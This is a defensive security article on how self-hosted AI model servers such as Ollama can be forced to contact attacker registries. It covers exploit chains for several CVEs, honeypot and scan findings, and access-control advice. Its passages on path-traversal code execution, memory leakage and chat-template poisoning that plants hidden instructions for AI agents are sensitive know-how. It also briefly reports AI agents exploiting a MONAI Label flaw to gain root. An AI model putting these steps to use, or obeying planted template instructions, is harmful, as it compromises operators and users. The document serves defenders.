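KServe runs model servers on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across several machines. It takes a storage address from the deployment's configuration, and a helper container normally downloads the model before the server's container starts. The helper needs its own row because it may hold storage credentials and its connections won't appear in the server's logs. If the address points to a disk volume inside the cluster, KServe can load the model without an outside connection.

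### Container images

Before a container can start, its image has to be on the machine that will run it, which Kubernetes calls a *node*. If the image is missing, software on the node downloads it. This download happens before the container exists, so the container's network rules can't apply to it. Blocking all outbound traffic from the vLLM container therefore doesn't restrict the node.

The image's address comes from the deployment's configuration, so the inventory should name everyone who can edit that configuration. The node uses registry credentials stored in the cluster, and the model server never needs access to them. The download's timing is less predictable than that of other start-up downloads. A node may download the image months after the first installation, for example when Kubernetes moves the container to a new machine. A firewall rule that blocks the registry could therefore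 go unnoticed until a machine fails.

### Why the list will have gaps

NVIDIA's *AICR build/CI registry egress* shows how much a careful inventory can miss. It lists every package or container registry that a program finds in an NVIDIA project's configuration files. The list concerns the machines that build and test the software, not a running model server, but an operator who reads configuration files would face the same problems.

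The list has 26 entries under "Distinct hosts", and five of them supply container images. Three entries, "apt", "homebrew" and "github-actions", are names of package tools and a build service rather than hostnames, so a firewall would need the actual addresses they connect to.

NVIDIA says the inventory is incomplete and explains what it leaves out. Some scripts assemble addresses from variables while they run, so the full addresses don't appear in any file. The tool also doesn't search the program's source code for addresses, so it misses the ones written there. Installing one package can also bring in further container images, which NVIDIA lists separately.

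Logging real traffic would catch many of these fetches, but only those that happen during the test. If no request includes an image URL, for example, the log will not show that the server fetches images from URLs. Operators need both methods and should repeat them after an upgrade or a change of model.

### A filled-in inventory

Suppose a small company runs vLLM on Kubernetes and offers a multimodal model to its customers. It processes some requests overnight in batches, and its staff try out other models on an internal Ollama server. Its inventory might look like this:

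| Fetch path | Who supplies the address | When | What connects | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama pull and push | Anyone who can call Ollama's API; the registry, through redirects | Management call | Ollama container | Ollama's key for registry logins |
| Media in a chat request | Any customer; the media host, through redirects | Inference request | vLLM container | Hugging Face token, cloud access |
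| Media in a batch file | Anyone who can add to the file | Overnight job | Batch runner's container | Hugging Face token, cloud access |
| Model weights | Operator | Start-up | vLLM container | Hugging Face token |
| Container images | Anyone who can edit the deployment | When a node lacks the image | Node | Registry login |
| Telemetry | The software's maker | While running | Either server's container | Depends on the program |

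The company could remove some of these paths. If its customers' apps can send the image itself, vLLM doesn't need to accept image URLs. The vLLM container can start in offline mode without a Hugging Face token if the weights are already in a local cache, and then anyone who attacks the container through a chat request can't steal the token from it.

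## What an attacker can do once the server connects

A callback alone does a server little harm. To do more, the attacker needs a registry that can answer the server's requests, and the most serious attacks also require an unpatched flaw. Stealing data usually also requires a push to get the data off the server.

### Confirmation that the server obeys

Zenity Labs judged that the callers it recorded in spring 2026 had only collected callbacks. It expected them to go on to deliver a hostile model or probe the internal network through error messages.

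A callback confirms that a stranger can use the pull call and that the server can reach any outside host the stranger names. Most of the attacks below depend on both. This information can stay useful for months. Zenity's honeypots recorded the last of these requests on 11 April 2026, and in December VulnCheck listed a new flaw in the same pull call as exploited. The requests and the exploitation may be unrelated, but anyone who had kept a list of responding servers from April could have targeted them without searching for them again.

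Updating Ollama doesn't prevent the callback, because contacting the registry named in a pull is normal behaviour.

### Delivery of an untrusted model

To deliver a model, the attacker replaces the recording server with a working registry. Wiz's *Probllama* points out that anyone can set one up. The registry returns a valid manifest and files that match their digests, so the pull succeeds. The network has to let the whole download through, but the attacker doesn't need a flaw in Ollama.

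What an attacker can do depends on the server. A download was enough to take over a TorchServe machine. An Ollama model, however, consists mainly of weights, settings and a *chat template*, the pattern that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, so a hostile model normally affects only the people and programs that use it.

The template is a good place to hide instructions. In August 2026 the security company Oasis Security disclosed CVE-2026-65105, a flaw in how NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, NemoClaw, set up Ollama on Windows. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the setup exposed Ollama's API without a login, and that a malicious web page could reach it through DNS rebinding. Ollama normally checks which website a browser's request comes from, but *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to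 Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) explains that rebinding defeats this check when Ollama listens on a non-local address.

The web page could then call /api/create, the endpoint for creating models, to add instructions to a model's template. These instructions would apply to every later conversation and would be hidden from the agent software. This is worse for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may be able to send messages or change files.

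Oasis's attack changed a model already on the machine and needed no pull. A hostile registry could put the same kind of instructions in the template of a model it supplies, but the attacker would have to get someone to use that model. Ollama stores the downloaded model under the registry's host name, so it doesn't replace the "gemma3" that people already use. An attacker with access to the whole API could probably copy the downloaded model to a familiar name, but rewriting the existing model's template would be simpler.

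A forced pull is most useful to an attacker when the operator has blocked the create and copy calls but left pull open. A registry allow-list or an egress filter stops the delivery unless the hostile model is on an approved registry, and even reputable hubs have hosted malicious models.

### Crashing the server

A hostile registry can also crash an Ollama server, without needing a login, by sending it bad data. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that downloads a model's parts. Bad data can make the function read past the end of an array.

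Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, reported this vulnerability to Ollama in May 2025. It asked in July whether Ollama had received the report, said in September that it planned to publish, and published its advisory in July 2026. The advisory names no fixed version and recommends restricting who can interact with Ollama. The function's name suggests that the attack requires a connection to the attacker's registry, in which case egress filtering would also prevent it.

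### Probllama: writing files through a false digest

The best-known flaw that lets an attacker turn a pull into code execution is CVE-2024-37032, which Wiz named "Probllama". Ollama fixed it in May 2024, but a very similar flaw appeared two years later.

Ollama names each stored part of a model after its digest, which the registry supplies. Before version 0.1.34, Ollama built the file's path from the digest without checking that it was a hash. In a file path, "../" means the folder above, so a registry could send a "digest" made of many "../" steps followed by another location, and Ollama would write the downloaded data to that location, outside the model folder. This kind of flaw is called *path traversal*.

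Wiz showed how an attacker could use it to take over a server running in Docker:

1. The attacker asks the server to pull a model from a registry the attacker runs.
2. The registry's manifest contains a false digest, and Ollama saves the attacker's program library at the location it gives.
3. A second write changes /etc/ld.so.preload, a Linux file listing libraries that every new process must load.
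4. The attacker sends an ordinary chat request. Ollama starts a new process to answer it, and the process loads the attacker's library.

The second and third steps require the server to make outbound connections to the registry. By the fourth step, the files are already on the server, and the attacker only needs to send it a request.

The attack was easy in Docker because Ollama ran there as root, the Linux administrator account, and could overwrite system files. Wiz wrote that it also had a method for servers that didn't run as root, but did not publish it. Running Ollama under an ordinary account is still sensible, but it may not have protected old versions from the attack.

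Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May 2024. Ollama committed a fix about four hours later and released it on 8 May. On 10 June, Wiz still found many vulnerable servers exposed to the internet, and it waited until 24 June to publish.

The fix made Ollama accept only digests in the form of a real hash. According to the security company Miggo, Ollama had previously accepted digests that were the wrong length, contained non-hexadecimal characters or began with "../". The Go Vulnerability Database identifies the corrected function as GetBlobsPath.

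Zenity describes Probllama as a possible next step for the attackers it recorded in 2026, but does not mention that version 0.1.34 fixed it. Probllama works only on servers that nobody has updated since spring 2024, so a newer server can be vulnerable to the redirect flaw CVE-2026-5530 but not to Probllama.

### CVE-2026-103663: the same mistake in another function

Ollama later had a second function, digestToPath, that turned digests into file locations. It belonged to the separate code for transferring tensors, and the check added to GetBlobsPath didn't protect it.

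*Submit #797576* (davidrochester, 2026), the first public warning, reported in April 2026 that version 0.20.2 accepted a local file's path as a digest during a pull, and that a push would then upload that file. When it finishes, the published script deletes the models it used, so finding no suspicious models on the server doesn't rule out an attack.

OSV's *CVE-2026-7020* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 2.9 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult, reveals a little information and can't change any files. An operator who installs updates in order of severity would have installed this fix last.

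CVE-2026-103663 concerns the same function and has much worse consequences. *Ollama Ollama* (Torres, 2026), a page on the vulnerability tracker ExploitPulse, reproduces the description. An attacker without a login can make Ollama pull a manifest that has a path in place of a layer's digest, and Ollama then writes a malicious program file outside the model folder. If Ollama can write to /usr/lib/ollama, as it can by default in most of its Docker images, the attacker can put the file there. Ollama loads it at the next restart and runs it as root. Version 0.35.0 fixed the flaw.

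The two CVE entries may describe the same flaw, which davidrochester used to read files and someone else later used to write them. If so, the flaw stayed open from at least version 0.20.2 until 0.35.0. The published descriptions don't make clear whether this is the case, but both attacks begin with a path in the digest field, so a strict check of the field's format should stop both.

Both Probllama and CVE-2026-103663 require a server that pulls from a hostile registry and can write to sensitive folders. With Probllama, the attacker could run their code immediately by sending a chat request, while with the newer attack, the attacker has to wait for a restart. The wait may be short if the attacker can also crash the server, because operators often set containers to restart automatically.

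An egress filter added after the file has arrived won't stop the next restart from running it. It is therefore safer to replace a suspect container with a new one made from a clean, updated image than to restart it.

On 9 December 2026, VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-103663 as exploited, citing public reports of attacks. Torres had not confirmed the attacks independently, and neither CISA nor the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the flaw in its list of exploited vulnerabilities that day. The evidence of exploitation therefore comes from one company's listing, which doesn't show how many servers attackers reached. That is still enough reason to update, especially as the fix is easy to get. Ollama's releases had reached 0.40.x in November, so operators who had kept up with them were protected before the listing appeared.

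The ExploitPulse page could mislead a quick reader about whether an attacker needs prior access. According to its outline of a likely attack, the attacker "needs access to the system first", but according to its description, the attacker can be remote and needs no login. The description is more reliable because the site derives the outline from the type of flaw.

### Theft of a registry login

CVE-2025-51471 lets a hostile registry steal the token that Ollama uses to log in to its own registry. The hostile registry demands a login and gives the address of a token service, which Ollama contacts. According to Wiz, Ollama did not check that this address belonged to the same domain as the registry that supplied it.

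In the usual container login, the registry tells the client where to get a token, and the client gets one and repeats its first request with the token attached. A hostile registry can name Ollama's real token service. Ollama would presumably get a genuine token there and send it to the hostile registry, which fits Wiz's statement that the stolen tokens are for registry.ollama.ai.

In this version of the attack, the second connection goes to a legitimate address that many operators have to allow, so an egress filter can stop the attack only by blocking the first connection, to the hostile registry. If an attacker took over a registry the operator had approved, the filter would allow both connections.

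The value of the token depends on the account it is linked to. A token from a developer's server might let an attacker upload models under the developer's name or download private ones. If nobody has added the server's public key to an account, the token is probably of little use to an attacker.

The flaw's severity score is 6.9, or medium, on the assumption that the attacker has to trick a user into pulling from a malicious server. If the server lets strangers request pulls, the attacker can send the request without involving a user, which raises the score to 7.5, or high.

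It isn't clear which versions of Ollama are safe. The Go Vulnerability Database lists every version as affected, while GitHub (2025) gives 0.9.6 as the last affected version, which may only mean it was the newest when GitHub reviewed the flaw in July 2025. Neither names a fixed version. A scanner that uses GitHub's range would pass anything newer than 0.9.6, with no evidence that Ollama had fixed the flaw. Operators can't rely on an update and should restrict which registries Ollama contacts.

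### Upload of files

To steal data through a push, an attacker first has to make the data part of a model. davidrochester's redirect attack did this with pages from the internal network, and path traversal does it with files on the server.

Wiz demonstrated this with Probllama. The attacker used the file-writing flaw to plant a second manifest, which registered a new model on the server. One digest in that manifest was the path of a file the attacker wanted. When the attacker asked Ollama to push the model, Ollama read the file and sent it to the attacker's registry. CVE-2026-7020 gave a similar result two years later.

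These attacks need two outbound connections, one to fetch the false manifest and one to upload the file. Blocking either connection stops the attack. A registry allow-list that covers only pulls would normally be enough, because it keeps the server from fetching the false manifest, but it wouldn't stop Bleeding Llama.

### Bleeding Llama: upload of the server's memory

Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) is a flaw that lets an attacker make Ollama copy part of its own memory into a new model. The attack involves no pull. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, describes the attack as three calls to Ollama's API, none of which requires a login. The first uploads a model file, the second creates a model from it, and the third pushes the new model to the attacker.

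The file is in GGUF, a common format for model weights. Its header gives the shape of each tensor, and Ollama multiplied the dimensions to find out how many numbers to read (27 for a 3 by 3 by 3 tensor). Before version 0.17.1, Ollama didn't check that the file contained that many. If the header's dimensions implied a million numbers and the file held far fewer, Ollama kept reading into whatever was next in memory. Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents this, but Cyera's technical report explains that this code used a Go package that turns off the protection.

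Ollama read the memory during *quantization*, a conversion that usually makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. Losing precision would have garbled the stolen data, so Cyera's researchers labelled it as 16-bit numbers and asked Ollama to convert them to 32-bit. That conversion loses no information, so the attacker can reverse it and recover the original bytes. Cyera's demonstration declared a million numbers, which at two bytes each would cover about 2 MB.

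By this point the stolen data is in a model file on the server's disk. Cyera calls the flaw "pretty useless" without a way to get the data out, and the attacker does that with Ollama's push call. The create call allowed a web address as a model's name, so the attacker uses their own server's address as the new model's name, and push uploads the model there.

Cyera's test server was handling messages from three users at the time. The stolen memory contained their prompts, other models' system prompts and the machine's environment variables, which is where operators often keep passwords and API keys. Cyera adds that programmers who connect coding agents to Ollama expose more, because the agents' tool output passes through the same memory.

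The fix compares the declared number of elements with the size of the data before converting anything. On an unpatched server, an egress filter would stop the upload but not the copying, so the model file containing other people's prompts would remain on disk. A registry allow-list would help only if it covered push. Blocking only /api/pull would give an operator no protection.

Cyera states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. That description fits the Docker containers, but according to Ollama's FAQ and the CVE description reproduced by OSV (2026), default deployments accept only local connections.

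Operators had little chance to learn that the update was urgent. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. Ollama replied on 25 February with a proposed fix and asked the researcher to apply for a CVE number separately. The researcher warned that users wouldn't know to hurry if the fix wasn't called a security patch, but Ollama released it without that label. The CVE request, sent to MITRE in March, was still unresolved in late April. Another organisation, Echo, assigned a number on 28 April, and the CVE became public on 1 May. Until then, scanners that looked for known CVEs couldn't flag the flaw.

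### Code execution without a callback

If a callback is blocked, one route is closed, but the attacker may have others. Two flaws from November 2026 let an attacker run code by sending requests to the server, even if the server makes no outbound connections.

MONAI Label is server software that helps people label medical images. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server write files anywhere on it without logging in. The flaw affects all versions up to 0.8.5, and Suriq advises upgrading to 0.8.8. Probllama gave attackers a similar ability to write files, but they needed a registry to do it, whereas here they can send the file directly. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents used the flaw to get a root shell, which gives full control of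 the machine, and that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

The other flaw is in llama.cpp, a program for running models. Its RPC server lets one machine do part of the calculations for another. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) explains that an attacker without a login can make this server write to memory addresses they choose, which can crash it or let the attacker run code. The flaw affects builds from b11450 onward but before b12658, and has a severity of 9.3. ThreatRoundup lists no public exploit code and notes that the flaw was not on CISA's list.

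In both cases, an egress filter still makes it harder for an attacker who has gotten in to download more tools or join a mining network. It may not prevent theft, since a program on the server can send data back through the connection the attacker opened.

Ollama for Windows is also vulnerable through its automatic updater. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, reported two flaws in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5. In one of them, CVE-2026-42249, the updater built file paths from information in the update server's reply, so a false reply could place a program anywhere on the machine that Ollama could write to. The updates install silently. The attack needs an outbound connection, which Ollama makes on its own schedule to an address the operator may have deliberately allowed. The attacker must be able to tamper with the replies, which is much harder than sending Ollama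 a pull request. Limiting which registries Ollama can use would not prevent this attack.

An attacker who already controls another machine on the internal network can also get around a filter that covers only internet traffic. They could run the hostile registry on that machine and have Ollama pull from it, which could still lead to code execution on versions before 0.35.0. The filter has to cover internal addresses too.

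### What stops each attack

The table assumes that registry limits apply to both pull and push and take effect before the server looks up the name. It also assumes that the egress filter covers internal addresses and that the attacker doesn't control an approved registry.

| Consequence | Outbound connection needed | Does patching stop it? | Do registry limits stop it? | Does egress filtering stop it? |
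|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by callback | Name lookup or connection to the attacker's host | No | Yes | Stops the connection, but a lookup may get out |
| Untrusted model through a pull | Download from the attacker's registry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered template through the create call | None | No, because changing a template is a normal function | No | No |
| Crash during download | Probably the attacker's registry | No fixed version named | Probably | Probably |
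| Code execution, CVE-2024-37032 | Download from the attacker's registry | Yes, 0.1.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Code execution, CVE-2026-103663 | Download from the attacker's registry | Yes, 0.35.0 | Yes, unless the file is already there | Yes, unless the file is already there |
| Theft of a registry token, CVE-2025-51471 | The attacker's registry, then a token service | No confirmed fix | Yes | Yes, by blocking the first connection |
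| Upload of files, CVE-2026-7020 | Pull from the attacker's registry, then a push to it | Probably, 0.35.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Upload of memory, CVE-2026-7482 | Push to the attacker's registry | Yes, 0.17.1 | Yes, but not if they cover only pulls | Yes, though the copied memory stays on disk |
| Code execution in MONAI Label, CVE-2026-133968 | None | Yes, 0.8.8 | No | No |
| Code execution in llama.cpp's RPC server, CVE-2026-137567 | None | Yes, b12658 | No | No |

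## What honeypots and internet scans have recorded

Researchers have measured phone-home attacks with honeypots, which record what attackers try, and with internet scans. The scans contact real servers and read whatever is openly visible, such as the list of installed models, so they can find what attackers left behind.

### Requests that reached the decoys

GreyNoise's Ollama honeypots logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Most of those sessions were not part of the phone-home campaign but of a different one, so headlines about 91,000 attacks overstate the phone-home campaign's size.

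The other campaign began on 28 December and ran for eleven days. Two addresses probed more than 73 model endpoints, apparently to find misconfigured proxies that would give free use of paid models. Most of the messages were harmless, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, and were sent to see which model answered. Messages like these don't give the server an outside address to contact.

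The two addresses produced 49,955 and 30,514 sessions, or 80,469 together. Excluding those leaves 10,934 sessions, about 12% of the total. The headline number is therefore at least eight times too high as a count of the phone-home campaign's sessions.

Even 10,934 is only an upper limit on the number of pulls. It includes probes of a text-messaging feature that were made alongside the Ollama requests, and GreyNoise gives no separate total for pulls. It may also include more model-hunting, because the five prompts GreyNoise lists occurred 88,570 times, which is more than the two addresses' sessions. Either some sessions contained several prompts, or other callers were sending the same ones.

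The phone-home campaign peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. Its requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and used 580 callback domains. Nearly all the attacks (99%) shared one fingerprint, a signature calculated from the way a program formats its web requests. GreyNoise concluded that the senders used the same tool, probably the vulnerability scanner Nuclei, and ran it on rented servers rather than hijacked machines. Anyone can download Nuclei, so the shared fingerprint doesn't prove that one group controlled all 62 addresses.

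Zenity Labs recorded far less. Its honeypots, spread over several cloud providers, received a few dozen requests from three addresses between 24 March and 11 April 2026. The requests used 21 callback subdomains and were labelled as coming from 21 different desktop browsers. Several of the labels had a comma where a semicolon belongs, which suggests that a program generated them at random.

The evidence linking Zenity's data to the campaign GreyNoise reported is weak, though Zenity presents its data as an addition to that campaign. The requests Zenity recorded arrived about two months after GreyNoise's period ended, and none of Zenity's three addresses is among the five phone-home addresses GreyNoise published. The two sets may still overlap, because GreyNoise named only the busiest of its 62 sources. Zenity thinks the requests it recorded could be fragments of more than one campaign.

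A newer study, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), from the fraud-detection company Vectoral, covers a wider range of software. Its 14 decoys imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, a proxy for reaching many models through one interface. In four weeks from late October, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were only for model lists, version numbers or health checks. Attempts to tamper with models or administrative functions made up 0.7%, or roughly 3,000 requests, and came from 342 addresses.

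Some of Vectoral's visitors told the decoys to contact callback services. Three senders used the download call to try to scan the internal network. Zenity had described this technique in its report on the spring requests but hadn't seen anyone use it.

### Traces on real servers

On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet for open AI servers and read their model lists. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 54.8%, had signs of access by outsiders. When an outsider downloads or creates a model on a server, Ollama adds it to the list, where Rapid7 could see it.

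| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Markers such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys", some containing the server's own IP address | 3,091 |
| Models named after a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| Models named after a free tunnel or a throwaway registry such as ttl.sh | 1,721 |
| Models called "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" or "claude-3-opus" | 1,190 |
| Encoded file paths, for example to the Linux password file /etc/shadow | 55 |

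These rows add up to 7,874, which means many servers had more than one kind of trace. The second and third rows matter most because they count names that contain outside addresses. (A tunnel gives a program on a private machine a temporary public address, so an attacker could run a registry from a laptop.) Cornelißen doesn't report how far those two rows overlap, so the number of servers with at least one such name is between 1,817 and 3,538, or 24% to 46% of the open servers.

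The renamed models are weaker evidence of an intruder. Cornelißen says they are presumably small models under famous names, but an owner might have renamed them. Ollama's documentation has suggested giving a copy of a model an OpenAI name for programs that rely on one.

It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the markers, which alone appeared on 40% of the open servers. Some dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners either hadn't looked at the list or hadn't recognised what they saw.

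Decoys may have inflated these percentages, because a honeypot that lets strangers add models would collect the same traces as a neglected server. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, another second-hand summary of the scan, reports Rapid7's warning that exposure statistics should exclude likely decoys. Neither summary gives the number of decoys Rapid7 found or specifies whether its 7,675 servers include them.

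The encoded paths on the 55 servers pointed to password files, environment variables, cloud configuration and, on ten of the servers, Ollama's private key. The paths look like attempts to exploit Probllama. Rapid7 only read the lists, so it doesn't know which versions the servers were running or whether anyone obtained the files.

Rapid7 also found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use the owner's subscription through it. The stranger wouldn't need to exploit a flaw or make the server call back, which may be one reason strangers look for these servers. Rapid7 didn't test how many were signed in.

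### Does an address in a model's name prove a download?

Cornelißen describes the 1,817 servers as having downloaded models from a bare IP address. This interpretation is reasonable because Ollama stores a downloaded model under its registry's name, but the same kind of name can appear without any download.

Cornelißen notes that a stranger with access to an open server can also copy and create models. Copying gives an existing model a second name, and Ollama accepts a host and port as part of that name. Someone could copy "gemma3" to a name starting with "203.0.113.7:8080", and the server would add it to its list of models without contacting that address. The Bleeding Llama attack produced such a name with the create call.

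An attacker might do this to prepare an upload, because a push sends the model to the address in its name. So some of Rapid7's entries could be left over from attempted theft, which would be worse for the owner than a forced download.

The list shows that somebody successfully used one of Ollama's management calls, but not that the server made an outbound connection. Most entries probably come from pulls, because a pull takes a single request and a copy achieves nothing by itself. But "1,817 servers downloaded from unknown addresses" is an estimate based on names, not a count of downloads.

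Ollama's model list could help narrow this down because it gives each model's digest, and a copy has the same digest as the original. If an entry's digest matches another model on the server, someone probably copied it. Otherwise, the files came from outside or someone built a new model on the server. Neither Cornelißen nor Ransomfeed mentions comparing digests. Operators can do this on their own servers, though a log of outgoing connections would be better evidence.

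A server can also phone home to dozens of strangers and its model list will show no sign of it, because a pull aimed at an OAST address normally fails before it adds an entry. Strangers can also delete the models they added.

### What each method can prove

| What happened | Evidence from a honeypot | Evidence from a model list |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sent a request | Direct, with the time and the sending address | Only if the request left an entry |
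| The server connected to an outside address | Only for the decoy itself, if its operator allows the connection | Suggested by an address in a model's name |
| The server downloaded a model | Only for the decoy itself, if it performs real pulls | Stronger if no other model on the server has the same digest |
| An exploit worked | Usually only the attempt | None from the name alone |

The difference between the methods helps explain why pulls are a tiny share of honeypot traffic while traces appear on more than half of the open servers. An automated tool needs only a request or two to leave a marker on a server, and the marker can stay for months. Someone who checks the model list every few minutes produces far more traffic but leaves no trace. The share of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many servers have been touched.

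The attackers' own software provides better evidence of exploitation. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) analyses a Linux backdoor that finds its control server by decoding a short poem posted online. Builds that appeared from mid-November 2026 can also act as a model registry. When an Ollama server pulls a fake model from one of these registries, the model's file names make the server save a cryptocurrency-mining library outside Ollama's model folder.

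Somebody has built the working registry that the earlier campaigns lacked, which takes the attack well beyond a callback. The registry's existence doesn't show how many Ollama servers have pulled from it.

Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reported a larger number for what seems to be the same family of malware. The botnet, PoeLLM, was mostly on servers running AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The article appeared on 8 October, more than a month before the first builds known to include a false registry, so its 3,400 infections are not a count of servers that those builds infected through forced pulls.

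### Researchers or criminals?

GreyNoise thought researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible, mainly because of the OAST callbacks, a standard research technique. Zenity concluded that the activity went beyond typical bug bounty research. It looked up the three addresses it had identified on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security companies, and found participating addresses flagged as malicious. One was also an exit for Tor, a network that hides where its users' traffic comes from.

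Neither argument is strong. OAST services are public, so criminals can use them too, and Zenity points out that callback domains suggest automated testing but don't establish good intentions. On the other side, security companies may flag an address just for scanning the internet, which researchers also do. A rented server can inherit a bad reputation from its previous customer, and a Tor exit receives complaints about everyone who uses it. Zenity can't determine from the flags what these senders planned to do with the results.

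Another weakness of the bug bounty explanation is that probing unknown servers all over the internet is an inefficient way to find organisations that have agreed to pay hunters for reporting flaws. A hunter could collect callbacks first and look for paying owners afterwards, but a criminal could use the same method to find valuable targets.

The two companies were also judging different requests, months apart, so both could be right. GreyNoise did blame a "professional threat actor" for the separate model-hunting campaign, which came from two addresses with a history of attacks on more than 200 known vulnerabilities. Treating GreyNoise's two campaigns as one leads to errors about both their size and who was probably behind them.

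By November 2026, research could no longer explain all the recorded activity. A researcher might leave a marker to prove a point, although changing thousands of strangers' servers without permission is hard to defend. Using a registry to install a cryptocurrency miner is plainly criminal. GreyNoise's reading remains plausible for the callbacks it recorded in the winter, but it isn't a reason to treat a new, unexplained pull as harmless.

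### Why counts of exposed servers disagree

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000, largely because they measure different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys, counted every Ollama host seen over 293 days (reported by The Hacker News, January 2026). LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* counted servers that were open without a login at the time of writing.

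| Source | What it counted | When | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | Ollama servers open without a login | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Rapid7 | Open Ollama servers | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

A server that was open for one afternoon counts in the SentinelLABS total but would probably be missing from the other two. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts, or about 63,000, exactly once. It also describes a persistent core of 23,000 hosts that produced most of its observations. The size of this core is a better figure than the total to compare with the snapshots, although these hosts weren't necessarily all online on the same day.

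Changes in IP addresses may also have inflated the total. SentinelLABS found that 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Many of these providers change a customer's address from time to time. If the scanners identified hosts by address, they could have counted one home computer several times.

LeakIX counted 12,269 open servers and Rapid7 counted 7,675, but the two companies used different scanners, which may reach different networks and apply different rules for what counts as open. Some networks block known scanners, and Rapid7 may have removed suspected decoys. The drop is therefore not evidence that owners secured a third of their servers.

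Measuring a trend requires repeated counts by the same method, and Censys has published such counts only for a much broader group of programs than Ollama. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that Censys counted 164,088 servers exposing AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. Of the later total, 113,926 ran n8n, a workflow automation program. These totals don't show whether exposed Ollama servers became more or less common.

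Scan results also depend on how researchers find servers. Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) reports that Cisco's Talos team found just over 1,100 Ollama endpoints with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Only about 20% were hosting models that strangers could use. Intruder instead searched public records of website certificates for addresses beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm", which gave it just over 2 million hosts to scan. This method can find servers that a search for Ollama's usual port would miss, but it misses any server without such a name, and many of the hosts it finds may not run an inference server.

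None of these exposure counts measures how many servers are open to a phone-home attack. A scan can detect that a server responds, but testing whether it can connect to an unknown registry would require ordering it to pull from one, which would itself be a phone-home attack if done to a stranger's server. Rapid7's names give the closest estimate, though possible copies and decoys make it uncertain.

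A server's software version partly indicates what could happen after a successful connection. LeakIX found that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it identified still ran versions vulnerable to Probllama, almost two years after Ollama fixed the flaw.

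## Limiting who can order a download and from which registries

A phone-home attack on Ollama starts when a stranger calls /api/pull, so operators should first restrict who can call it. An allow-list then limits which registries the server can download from if an authorised caller makes a mistake or an attacker gets past the login.

### Keeping strangers away from the API

If only programs on the same machine use Ollama, it can stay on its default address, 127.0.0.1, which other machines on the network can't reach. Cornelißen suggests searching the service's configuration for OLLAMA_HOST, because the value 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. Someone may have set that value for a quick test and forgotten about it.

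Ollama doesn't check who is calling, so if other machines need the model, something in front of Ollama has to do so. The API keys described in Ollama's documentation control access to its cloud service at ollama.com, and creating one does not add a login to port 11434.

The usual solution is a *reverse proxy*, a program that receives requests, checks the caller's login and forwards the permitted ones. Ollama's FAQ includes a sample configuration for nginx, a popular proxy, but the sample forwards every path and requires no login. An operator who copies it only moves the open API from port 11434 to port 80. Cornelißen warns that operators must add the login themselves, both here and in the FAQ's examples for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, which give a local program a public address.

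On most machines, NVIDIA's NemoClaw now keeps Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and puts a proxy that requires a token on port 11435, according to The Hacker News. If setup finds Ollama listening on another address, it restarts Ollama on the local one. Otherwise, callers who could reach Ollama's own port could bypass the proxy.

### Separating chat from management

If a login is the only control, anyone who can chat with a model can also pull a new one. PyTorch's documentation lists a TorchServe setting, TS_ENABLE_MODEL_API, that controls whether users can add models through the API. Ollama's FAQ describes no equivalent, so the proxy has to distinguish chat requests from pull requests by their URL paths.

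Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, their report on the NemoClaw flaw, list what a caller can do with each part of Ollama's API. A proxy could divide the calls like this:

| Calls | What they do | Who should have them |
|---|---|---|
| /api/chat, /api/generate, /v1/chat/completions | Run a model | Logged-in users |
| /api/tags, /api/version | List the models, give the software version | Users whose programs need them |
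| /api/show, /api/me | Reveal system prompts and templates, or the machine's host name and public key | Administrators |
| /api/pull, /api/create, /api/delete, /api/signout | Add, change or remove models, or sign the server out of its account | Administrators |
| /api/push | Upload a model | Nobody, on a server that only runs models |

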